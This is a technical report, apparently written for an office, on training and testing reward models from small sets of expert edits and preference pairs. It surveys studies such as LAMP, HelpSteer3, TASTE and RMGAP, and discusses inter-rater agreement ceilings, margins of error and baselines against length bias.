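Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of paragraphs they hadn't seen before: the AI's original, a colleague's edit and an AI model's edit. They put the colleague's edit first 65% of the time. The LAMP edits are probably better training data than the office's, because the writers' only task was to improve the text.

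### Training on pairs, scores or both

Chakrabarty and colleagues turned the 1,000 training paragraphs into examples in three ways. In one LAMP example, the draft has an adjusted score of 3.3 and the edited text a score of 7.0:

| Version | What the model receives | What it has to predict | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Both texts | Which is better | 2,000 |
| Scores | One text | 3.3 for the draft, 7.0 for the edited text | 2,000 |
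| Combined | Both kinds of example | Both | 4,000 |

Each pair appears in both orders, so the model can't succeed by always choosing the text in one position. The scores add to the pair, which shows only that the edited text is better, by showing that the draft was poor and that the edit improved it a lot.

The most accurate models started from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model with about 0.4 billion parameters. The model condenses its internal states for a paragraph into one list of numbers, then converts that list into a score between 1 and 10. For pairs, it processes both paragraphs together and compares their lists. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, the pairs version never gives a text its own score, so the experiment is only a rough guide to what a standard reward model would learn from the same edits.

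### Accuracy on five test sets

The researchers tested the models on five sets of pairs:

| Test set | Texts in each comparison | Who decided which is better | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | A published author's paragraph and an AI imitation | Nobody; the researchers assumed the author's | 560 |
| Art or Artifice | Two long stories from a set of one *New Yorker* story and three AI stories | Three experts | 72 |
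| LAMP test | Two versions of one AI paragraph, unedited or edited | Three writers | 603 |
| Style Mimic | An award-winning author's paragraph and a student's imitation | Nobody; the researchers assumed the author's | 150 |
| LM Arena | Two chatbot answers to a creative request | Members of the public | 1,959 |

The next table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly. It includes three systems that the researchers did not train: Pangram, which detects AI-written text; o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI; and Skywork-8B, a general reward model.

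| Model | Average of the five | LAMP test | Style Mimic | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 67.7 | 71.2 | 67.0 | 99.5 | 54.2 | 46.8 |
| Scores | 73.4 | 76.1 | 59.3 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 51.0 |
| Combined | 74.3 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 99.8 | 80.6 | 51.0 |
| Pangram | 65.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 48.4 |
| o3 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 59.6 |
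| Skywork-8B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 90.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 |

Adding scores to the pairs raised the average from 67.7% to 74.3%, so the edits alone did not produce the best result. But the average gives all five tests equal weight, and about four-fifths of the gain comes from Art or Artifice, which has only 12 writing prompts. Without that test, the average rises from 71.1% to 72.7%. Its stories run to thousands of words, while the training paragraphs had at most 400, and the model trained only on pairs had to process two stories at once. The scores may mainly have helped the model handle long texts.

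The version trained only on scores did almost as well as the combined one, but it still depended on the edits because half of its training texts were edited paragraphs. For the office, this is a reason to ask specialists for a score before and after each edit, which takes a few seconds.

Other research supports collecting some measure of how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that treats agreement between annotators as a sign of a strong preference. On one benchmark, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using about 30% fewer pairs. If the office got the same benefit, its 220 pairs would work as well as about 314 pairs used with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

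### Quality or the marks of human editing

A model could fit the LAMP pairs, like the office's pairs, just by learning to recognise human writing. Pangram does only that, and its average of 65.0% is close to the 67.7% of the model trained on pairs.

Results on Synthetic Mirror can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the human text is always the right answer. The trained models' near-perfect results there are therefore little evidence that they can judge quality.

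The LAMP test is only slightly more informative. The average rankings in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* imply that writers preferred a colleague's edit to either alternative about 75% of the time. A model that could only recognise human editing, and guessed when neither text contained any, would be right in 75% of the two-thirds of comparisons that include a human edit and 50% of the rest, or about 67% overall. The trained models scored between 71% and 76%, but they were predicting the majority view of three writers, which is probably easier to match than one writer's ranking.

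Style Mimic provides better evidence that the combined model learned more than how to detect AI text. People wrote both texts in each pair, so Pangram did no better than guessing, while the combined model was right 67% of the time. But the researchers assumed, without having a judge compare the two, that an award-winning author's paragraph is better than a student's imitation of it. The untrained o3 did just as well as the combined model.

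The combined model scored 51% on LM Arena, about the same as chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the public's judgements are broader and noisier. The public may also like some of the ornate phrases that trained writers delete. So a reward model that learns a few experts' standards can be useless for predicting what other people prefer, which matters if the office's clients and specialists want different things.

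Chakrabarty and colleagues also took edited paragraphs from the test set and applied the writer's changes one at a time. Each change raised the median score by 0.2 points, although the model had trained only on paragraphs with none or all of their changes applied. They interpret this as sensitivity to small improvements, but a model that scored paragraphs by the amount of human wording would produce the same pattern.

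In a later experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 paragraphs written by people to the training data. They gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a score of 10 and every one by a published student a 7.5. The retrained model gave new passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, and passages by various AI models medians between 4.8 and 6.6. This test can't establish the researchers' conclusion that AI models are poor writers unless the prompt supplies good material, though it may be true. The AI drafts in the training data had average scores of about 5, while the added human paragraphs got 7.5 or 10 because of who wrote them, so the model had learned to score people higher before it saw the new passages.

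The office could test its reward model for this problem in an afternoon. A specialist would rewrite 20 approved drafts in their own words, trying to keep the quality the same. If the reward model consistently scores the rewritten versions higher, it has learned to favour the specialist's writing style.

### Choosing between AI texts

An office needs a reward model that can choose between AI-written texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this with nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing text. Language models trained on the LAMP edits then produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the combined reward model scored them. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below its draft.

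For each draft, three writers ranked the original, a randomly chosen revision and the revision with the highest reward model score. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. The same editing model wrote both revisions, so the difference between 2.09 and 1.58 comes from choosing with the reward model. The random revisions ranked only slightly better than the originals.

The writers preferred the higher-scoring text 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer agreed with the reward model 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The writers' disagreements with each other limit how high these figures could go. Because agreement rises with the score difference, an application could keep the higher-scoring draft when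 the difference is large and show a specialist both drafts when it is small.

This result supports the reward model much more strongly than the near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror does. It doesn't completely rule out the other explanation, because the editing models had learned to imitate human editors, and some revisions may have imitated them more closely than others. If so, the writers also liked the closer imitations.

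The reward model's scores matched the writers' preferences most closely on fiction, which made up most of its training data. Its highest-scoring revisions also ranked first for marketing text, which LAMP doesn't contain, but by a smaller margin. A reward model trained on an office's log of mostly annual statements would likely show a similar loss of accuracy on pension transfers.

### Is there a minimum number of comparisons?

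An influential earlier experiment suggests that 1,000 pairs should have taught a reward model almost nothing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data, using labels from a larger reward model instead of people. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that number, they all improved with more data.

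Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not. Larger models did not get past the threshold much earlier. The researchers note in a footnote that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to the set-up.

More recent models have learned from much less data. In *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B chose the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and a strong public reward model scored its choices. The average score rose from 0.68 after training on 100 pairs to 1.43 after training on 1,000, which is half the old threshold.

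One reason is that the starting models have improved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used models from the GPT-3 series, which had to learn from the comparisons much of what distinguishes a good answer from a bad one. A newer model already represents many of these distinctions, so it only has to learn which ones people care about. Tao and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this. They left all 8 billion parameters of the language model unchanged and trained only a small network that converts its internal state into a score. With 1,000 pairs about helpful and harmless answers, the small network scored 1.43, compared with 1.49 when they retrained the whole model. On summaries of Reddit posts, the small network did better, with 0.78 against 0.69.

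The tasks also differ, so it is hard to say how much the newer models contributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used many kinds of instruction and labelled one answer as better however small the difference. LAMP covers one kind of task, and its edits change the drafts in similar ways. A few hundred examples may be enough for a reward model to learn that writers delete clichés but far too few for it to learn what makes a good answer to any request.

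The number of comparisons can also be misleading. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies newer models with training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt has 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covers only two prompts. The office's 220 edits are each for a different request, which should help a reward model more with new requests than 220 comparisons about a single request would.

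### Small sets against large ones

More recent datasets are much larger than LAMP. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators compared two AI answers to each of 40,476 prompts. Three to five people judged each pair and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

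The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter starting model on different parts of the data. They tested the results on RM-Bench, which includes wrong answers with an attractive style, and on JudgeBench, which consists of difficult questions with right and wrong answers:

| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
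| Other languages only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| An earlier general dataset | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| All the English parts | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

A reward model trained on only the science comparisons, an eighth of the data, did as well as one trained on the full dataset. The best result on RM-Bench came from training on the 8,063 comparisons in languages other than English, even though RM-Bench doesn't test those languages. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to answer length. Making the wrong answer longer reduced the accuracy of the model trained on English comparisons from 84.6% to 59.8%, but reduced the accuracy of the model trained on other languages only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A smaller set can be better if its labels don't favor longer answers.

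The model trained only on code did poorly on JudgeBench's code questions, scoring 54.8%. Annotators had instructions to consider comments and coding style, while JudgeBench measures only whether the code is correct. The reward model may have learned the annotators' standards well and failed because the test used different ones. An office could make the same mistake by testing a reward model on accuracy when its reviewers mostly correct tone.

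*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger dataset, with 40 million pairs from public sources. In tests on an early version of it, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. But about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

They also compared ways of checking the pairs. Having language models do it raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate experiment, how the people worked made a large difference:

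| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs, for comparison | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and rules for checking facts and code | 74.2 |

Three groups of pairs that gave similar results beforehand can still differ by up to 0.6 points, so the first improvement may be chance. The last improvement is much larger, and it suggests that the office would gain more by giving each reviewer the source files and time to check them than by collecting several times as many quick decisions.

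These experiments show that above a few thousand comparisons, better labels can help more than additional ones. None of them shows that 220 pairs are enough. The smallest part of HelpSteer3 has 22 times as many, and thousands of annotators contributed to the dataset.

### Starting from a general reward model

An office with few labels can start from a reward model already trained on other people's preferences, then train it further on the office's own labels. *WorldPM* (2025) tested this by training models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums, then on smaller sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human judgements. At all three sizes, the models did better than models trained on the smaller set alone, by more than 5% on many of the tests.

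More forum data steadily improved the models' ability to detect deceptive answers, but did not steadily improve their predictions of subjective preferences from a small number of people. A general reward model may therefore be able to identify wrong answers but still need the office's own labels to learn its house style.

The general model's preferences can also be wrong for the task. Skywork-8B scored 93% on RewardBench, a popular general test, but 54% on the LAMP test and 34% on Style Mimic, where it gave the student's imitation the higher score in two-thirds of the pairs. Further training has to undo such a preference before the model can learn the right one.

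With only 220 pairs, a developer could leave the general model unchanged and learn a small correction:

new score = general score + w · h

Here h is the list of numbers the model uses internally to represent the text, and w is a list of weights learned from the office's pairs. A penalty on large weights keeps w near zero unless many pairs support the same adjustment. If the pairs show no consistent preference, the new scores will stay close to the general ones, which limits the damage a small, noisy log can do.

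### Making more pairs from a few real ones

Another way to stretch a small dataset is to generate artificial pairs. The usual method has a language model write new answers and another model label them, which takes a lot of computing. Tao and colleagues propose LENS, which generates no text at all. It works in four steps:

1. The language model converts each preferred and rejected answer into a long list of numbers.
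2. A small network learns to compress each list into 16 numbers and expand it again. Its training also pushes preferred and rejected answers apart.
3. LENS adds a little random noise to the compressed versions and expands them, which produces lists for answers that nobody wrote.
4. A small reward model trains on the real and artificial lists together.

Starting from 1,000 real pairs, they expanded the data up to eight times. The table gives the average score of the answers that each reward model chose, according to the same public reward model as before:

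| Data | Real pairs only | Eight times the data, new text | Eight times the data, LENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless answers | 1.43–1.49 | 1.93 | 2.20 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.69–0.78 | 1.23 | 1.48 |

LENS took 0.4 hours and the text method took 5.2. With 100 real pairs expanded to four times the data, LENS raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, still well below the 1.43 from 1,000 real pairs. Adding noise directly to the long lists had almost no effect, so the compression step matters. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the chosen answers in these tests, so the gains may not reflect what readers would prefer.

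LENS may suit edits less well than ordinary comparisons. Tao and colleagues prove that an artificial pair keeps the original order if the real answers differ in value by more than the errors from noise and compression. A draft and its lightly edited version produce almost identical lists, so a little noise could reverse their order. Artificial pairs also repeat every bias in the real ones, such as a specialist's wording if it appears in all 220 preferred texts.

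### Asking for reasons

A label shows which text is better but not why, and a reward model trained on few examples can easily learn the wrong reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues added written explanations when they trained Llama 3.1 70B on the LAMP pairs. Two professional writers supplied five examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an explanation for every pair. Average accuracy on the five tests rose from 57.6% to 70.2% when the explanations were part of the training input, and to 67.3% when the model learned to write them itself. The explanations were not available during testing.

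About three-quarters of the larger gain came from Synthetic Mirror and Art or Artifice. On the LAMP test, accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.9%. Even with explanations, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse on average than the much smaller ModernBERT model trained on pairs and scores.

Claude also had to guess why the writers made their edits. If a specialist in the office added a retirement date that the client had mentioned by phone, a language model reading the log would probably invent a plausible reason for the edit. It is safer to have the specialists give their own reasons. *RightDiff* (2026) uses the explanations that HelpSteer3's annotators wrote to check whether a reward model bases its judgements on the right differences between two answers.

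*RightDiff* also describes a way to choose informative examples. The reward model judges each pair eight times, and the last stage of training uses only the pairs it judges correctly two to six times. The office could use a similar method to choose which pairs of drafts its specialists compare. It wouldn't have correct labels for those pairs, so it would pick the ones on which the model's eight judgements are most evenly split.

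### Writing the preferences down

A few hundred edits may be more useful as written instructions than as training data. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes CIPHER, which requires no training. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of what the user seems to want, such as bullet points or a casual tone. For a new request, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier requests, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt.

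They tested CIPHER for 200 rounds, so it had about as many edits to learn from as the office has. GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the kind of source document. The table gives the total edit distance:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all requests | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
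| The user's true preferences in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. In the row for a single description, mixing preferences from different documents made the summaries worse than no learning at all, which is a risk for an office with several kinds of report. Even CIPHER's descriptions were often wrong. The kind of document they matched best was the right one in roughly half of cases, compared with a fifth or a quarter for guessing.

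There is little evidence from people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, each with one from CIPHER and one from a method that put past edits directly in the prompt. The majority preferred CIPHER's summary in 11 pairs. Real specialists' preferences would also be less tidy than those of a simulated user with five listed preferences.

CIPHER changes what the AI system writes but doesn't score anything. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) turns preference pairs into written criteria for scoring, again without training. A language model proposes criteria that explain each pair and revises them if they fail to predict which response was preferred. The method then reduces these criteria to a small set that covers as much as possible with little repetition.

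Written criteria are much easier to correct than a reward model's parameters. If the list includes "mentions the client's retirement date", a specialist can see that it came from ungrounded edits and delete it. The criteria can also help while the log is still small, and the office can check them against every new edit.

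## Expert disagreement and the accuracy that can be measured

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs it was not trained on. They report its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the text an expert preferred. Experts who judge the same pairs often disagree, and no reward model can match both sides. Whether an accuracy of 75% is good therefore depends on how often the experts agree with each other.

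### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose every pair has a shared answer, which all the experts would reach with enough time and care, and each expert gives it with probability a. Two experts agree if both give the shared answer or both miss it. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a, and ignoring the solution in which the experts are usually wrong, gives

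a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two experts agree on 77% of pairs, then A = 0.77, √(2A − 1) ≈ 0.735, and a ≈ (1 + 0.735)/2 ≈ 0.87. Each expert gives the shared answer about 87% of the time, ten points more often than they agree with each other.

A reward model that always found the shared answer would score only 87% against one expert's labels, because the expert misses the other 13%. A model exactly as good as an expert would score 77%. In general, a model that finds the shared answer with probability m has

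measured accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − a)

so a measured 60% corresponds to about 64% against the shared answer. Taking the majority view of three experts as the label raises the ceiling from 87% to 95%.

These figures are too optimistic if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose 54% of the pairs have an obvious answer and the experts guess at random on the rest. They agree on all the obvious pairs and half of the others, which again makes 77%. Each expert is then right only 77% of the time, and a perfect model can't score higher than that. The difficulty of real pairs varies less sharply, so if the experts' errors are independent, 77% agreement implies a ceiling between 77% and 87%.

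Errors that the experts share distort measured accuracy more than independent errors do. Suppose a confident tone misleads every expert on the same 10% of pairs, and their other errors are independent. If any two experts agree on 77% of all pairs, each expert is right on only about 76%. A perfect reward model would therefore score about 76% against an expert's labels, while a model that made the experts' shared errors but was right on every other pair would score about 86%.

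### When experts want different things

Sometimes no shared answer exists. Suppose specialists 1 and 2 in the office like brief reports, specialists 3 and 4 like detailed ones, and nobody makes mistakes. In 35% of the pairs, one report is brief and the other detailed. Specialists with the same taste always agree, and specialists with different tastes agree on 65% of pairs. Averaged over the six ways to pick two specialists, agreement is again 77%. The formula would give each specialist an error rate of 13%, although the true rate is zero.

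A reward model trained on everyone's labels will learn that brief and detailed reports are preferred equally often and give them the same score, even though none of the four specialists considers them equal. It can predict at most about 83% of the four specialists' labels correctly. Two reward models, one for each taste, could predict them all. Giving each reviewer separate cut-points doesn't help, because cut-points account for differences in strictness but not for opposite tastes.

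The office can use two simple checks to tell whether specialists disagree because of error or taste. It can calculate the agreement rate for each pair of specialists instead of one average, since differences in taste tend to produce groups who agree with each other. It can also have each specialist judge some pairs of outputs again after a few weeks. Specialists who make random errors will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict a colleague, while specialists with settled tastes will repeat their choices.

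Experts disagree for different reasons. For a benchmark of research judgement described in *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton recorded AI safety researchers discussing why they had rated the same research proposals differently. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Together these make up about a third of the disagreements, and more care or a better draft could prevent most of them. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which only an experiment could settle. In 21% the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and there may be no right answer. A language model sorted the transcripts, so the percentages are approximate.

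### Ten researchers and 92 pairs

*TASTE* measures how well AI models predict which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

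In the first round, two researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. By the formula, even a perfect judge would match only about 62% of such labels. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 68% by keeping only the preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussing them with a partner. They compared these preferences with those of the two researchers who had not taken part in that discussion, so the increase isn't just due to one partner persuading the other.

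The discussions may have contributed less than the confidence ratings. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. Among strongly confident preferences, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, the nine-point difference could easily be chance. An office with limited time should probably start by asking specialists how sure they are, since that takes only a click.

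The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. This figure is for pairs with a clear favourite, so reviewers choosing between two decent drafts of a pension report cannot be expected to agree as often.

The 77% figure is also not quite the agreement rate in the formula. The benchmark's labels come from one confident researcher comparing both proposals, while the check often combines scores that two people gave separately. Baig and colleagues think combining separate scores slightly understates agreement, since people use a five-point scale differently. If the labels were right 95% of the time, 77% agreement would mean that the other researchers were right 80% of the time, and a perfect model would score 95%.

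Of the 19 AI models in the August comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest scored about 41%. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

### How much 92 pairs can show

With n independent pairs and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

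The 95% margin of error for 60% accuracy on 92 pairs is 1.96 × √(0.24/92), or 10 points, so Fable 5's accuracy on similar pairs could be between 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and 70%. The researchers' 77% comes from 85 pairs and has a margin of 9 points, so the two ranges overlap slightly. The true margins are wider because the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, and one proposal can appear in ten pairs. A judge who overlooks a flaw in that proposal may get all ten wrong.

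The best of many models may also owe part of its score to luck. If 19 judges chose independently of one another and of the researchers' preferences, the best would score about 60% on average. AI models tend to make similar choices, so the best score from luck alone would probably be somewhat lower. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. These gains are some evidence of real skill, although both tests used the same pairs.

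A score a few points below chance (50%) is as uninformative as one a few points above. A score far below chance would mean that the model reliably picks what researchers reject, so reversing its choices would give a useful judge. Wang's rerun is still some evidence against the idea that newer general models will predict these preferences without further work.

A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had given a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection is fair to *TASTE* as a measure of research judgement, but it matters less for an office, whose reviewers may spend even less time on a draft.

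Agreement with experts can also be the wrong target. Anthropic, summarising the study, explains that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify. Models look much better on tasks where results can be measured. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had AI models design and interpret experiments on eight research tasks, and measured how much computing they needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The two benchmarks don't conflict, because designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals. But an office that can check whether a tax rate was correct should test its reward model on that directly, and use preferences only for matters such as tone and emphasis.

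*TASTE* tests AI models as judges that follow written instructions. Nobody trained a reward model on the ten researchers' preferences, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate what such training would achieve. On the LAMP test of writing quality, small trained models did much better than o3 without task-specific training. Training could also improve judgments of research proposals, or the researchers' preferences could be too inconsistent to learn.

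### What a small panel leaves out

Baig and colleagues recruited from one research centre and one fellowship programme, and warn that other safety researchers may have different preferences. The office's log is even narrower. Its 1,000 decisions come from only four reviewers, so the sample size for predicting what a fifth specialist would want is closer to four than to 1,000.

Suppose the office trains its reward model four times, each time leaving out a different specialist and testing the model on that person's decisions. The accuracies are 80%, 74%, 70% and 60%, averaging 71%. If we treat the four specialists as a random sample, the 95% margin of error on that average is about 13 points. The margin for predicting the accuracy on one new colleague is about 30 points, so the model might predict the newcomer's decisions very well or do worse than guessing. Collecting another 1,000 decisions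 from the same four people would hardly narrow this range.

The panel doesn't include the clients who receive the reports. Specialists may prefer precise terms that clients can't follow, so a reward model that learns the specialists' preferences perfectly can still select reports that clients misunderstand. The writing-quality model that predicted trained writers' choices did no better than chance at predicting the public's. The office could send a few clients two versions of a section and ask which is clearer, or ask each client a question that the section should have answered.

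The log also doesn't cover new kinds of task. If the office starts to write reports on inheritance, its specialists will apply standards that aren't in the log. Some of the old standards, such as getting the figures right, will still apply, but nobody can tell from the reward model's scores which ones don't.

### Preferences that the prompt states

One way to serve different readers is to describe them in the prompt and rely on the reward model to adjust its scores. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can do this. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each best answered by a different response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requested a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers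 at a community safety workshop. Because the responses stayed the same, a reward model that ranks them the same way every time can't pick the best one for all four prompts.

The best of 24 reward models chose the fitting response in 70% of pairs. When models had to pick it from all four responses, the highest success rate was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing, so an application using best-of-four selection would deliver the wrong style about half the time. More generally, a model can choose correctly in most pairs and still often fail to rank the right text first.

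Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the best pairwise accuracy, ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time. A 235-billion-parameter language model that wrote out its ranking was about as accurate but gave the same order 16% of the time. Of two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, the explicit reward model got 63% of pairs right and the one trained with DPO got 55%, which supports using explicit reward models for this purpose.

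Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, although the researchers inspected a fifth of the instances themselves. The gap between 70% and the highest achievable accuracy depends on how often real readers would choose the intended response. The benchmark also tests only preferences that the prompt states, which is easier than judging responses for a client who has never said how much detail they want.

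### Adapting to a new person from choices alone

When people don't state their preferences, a system can try to infer them from examples. Suppose a fifth specialist joins the office and compares 20 pairs of drafts. A developer could give a model these choices and a new pair in its input, and have it predict the specialist's next choice without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple version of this method can fail for new people however many examples it gets.

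They assume that each person scores a text by adding up its qualities, using their own weights, and chooses between texts according to the Bradley–Terry model. Their predictor is a transformer, the usual design for language models, with only one layer. It estimates a person's weights by averaging their choices and multiplying the averages by numbers set during training.

Suppose, to illustrate the problem, that each example pair differs by one point in either accuracy or tone. Choosing the better text counts as +1 and choosing the worse one as −1. The people in the training data give both qualities a weight of 1, so they choose the better text 73% of the time and their average score is 0.46. The predictor learns to multiply this average by 2.16 to recover the weight of 1.

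The new specialist gives accuracy a weight of 4 and tone a weight of 1. On accuracy they choose the better text 98% of the time, with an average of 0.96, and the predictor estimates a weight of 2.1 instead of 4. Suppose that in a new pair, text A is one point more accurate than text B but three points worse in tone. The specialist prefers A, because 4 − 3 = 1, but the predictor calculates 2.1 − 3 = −0.9 and chooses B. More examples would make the 0.96 more precise but wouldn't correct the weight. The average can never exceed 1, so it compresses strong preferences, and no single multiplier can correct this for everyone.

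The paper claims more than this proof supports. Its introduction calls adaptation from binary choices impossible even for expressive models with unlimited data, but the theorem covers only a predictor that applies one fixed linear step. The choices contain enough information for other methods to work. In the example, a developer who knows the Bradley–Terry formula can calculate the weight of 4 from the 98%, and ordinary logistic regression on the new specialist's choices can estimate the weights of many qualities at once. The result is a reason to fit a small correction for each new person, but it doesn't prove that their preferences can't be learned from approvals and comparisons.

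The experiments suggest that larger models have related difficulties. With simulated people, a GPT-2 model predicted 92.5% of choices for people like those in its training data and 69.4% for new people with different weights. Adding the time each choice took raised accuracy for the new people to 87.5%. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times give information about preference strength that the choices alone lack. On real choices by 42 people between risky food options, with 16 examples per prediction, accuracy for new people was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them.

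In a review log, a fast approval may only mean that the specialist didn't read the draft. Decision times from a dedicated comparison task, where the specialist has to read both texts, would be more useful. Sun, Xu and Wei acknowledge that reliable times may be hard to collect.

### Splitting the data for a test

Most developers set aside a random fifth of their examples for testing. For a review log, this gives an accuracy that is too high, because the test examples resemble the training examples more than future work will. The remedy is to set aside whole groups:

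| Group to set aside | What the test then measures | How the office could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | New work of a familiar kind | Keep every text for one request together |
| Reviewers | Agreement with a new colleague | Train four times, leaving out one specialist each time |
| Recent months | Work in the near future | Train on the first nine months and test on the last three |
| A kind of request | Unfamiliar work | Train without pension transfers and test on them |

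An edited draft and its final text have to stay together in either the training data or the test data. They can become separated when a developer also trains on single texts with scores or labels. If the draft is in the training data and the final text is in the test data, the model is tested on a report that shares most of its words with one whose score it has already learned. Retries, partly filtered edits and second reviews of one request also have to stay together for this reason. For annual statements, it is better to keep all of each client's reports together, since this year's statement may repeat last year's almost word for word.

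Testing by month is the most realistic of these for an office that will use the reward model next quarter, because it includes any changes in the meantime, such as a new policy or stricter reviewers. But the test data comes from a short period, when one specialist may have been on holiday.

With 220 pairs, every such test is small. Leaving out one specialist gives about 55 test pairs, and an accuracy of 75% on those has a margin of error of 11 points. The office should also avoid trying 20 versions of its reward model on the same test pairs and reporting the best, for the same reason that applies to the 19 models in *TASTE*. It can choose between versions on one set of pairs, then test the chosen version once on another set.

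### Baselines that use only a shortcut

An accuracy is only impressive if a much simpler rule can't reach it. Suppose the final text is longer than the draft in 165 of the office's 220 pairs, which is the share that the figures from Stiennon and colleagues' labelers imply. The rule "choose the longer text" then gets 75%. A reward model that gets 76% may have learned little else, and splitting the result shows whether it has:

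| Pairs | Number | Reward model right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text longer | 165 | 150 | 91% |
| Final text shorter | 55 | 17 | 31% |
| All | 220 | 167 | 76% |

This hypothetical model's scores depend mostly on response length. A good model would be clearly more than 50% accurate in the second row, where the preferred response is the shorter one. Real reward models show milder versions of the same fault, including the one trained on HelpSteer3's English comparisons.

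An AI-text detector such as Pangram can serve as a second baseline, since it can do well on edited pairs without judging quality. For single labels, the office needs a baseline that receives only the request, the reviewer and the hour. If this baseline predicts approvals as well as the reward model does, access to the draft isn't improving the reward model's predictions.

The reward model and the baseline should judge the same pairs, because then only the pairs on which they differ affect the comparison. If the reward model alone is right on 40 of 200 pairs and the baseline, a length rule, alone is right on 20, the reward model is ahead by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

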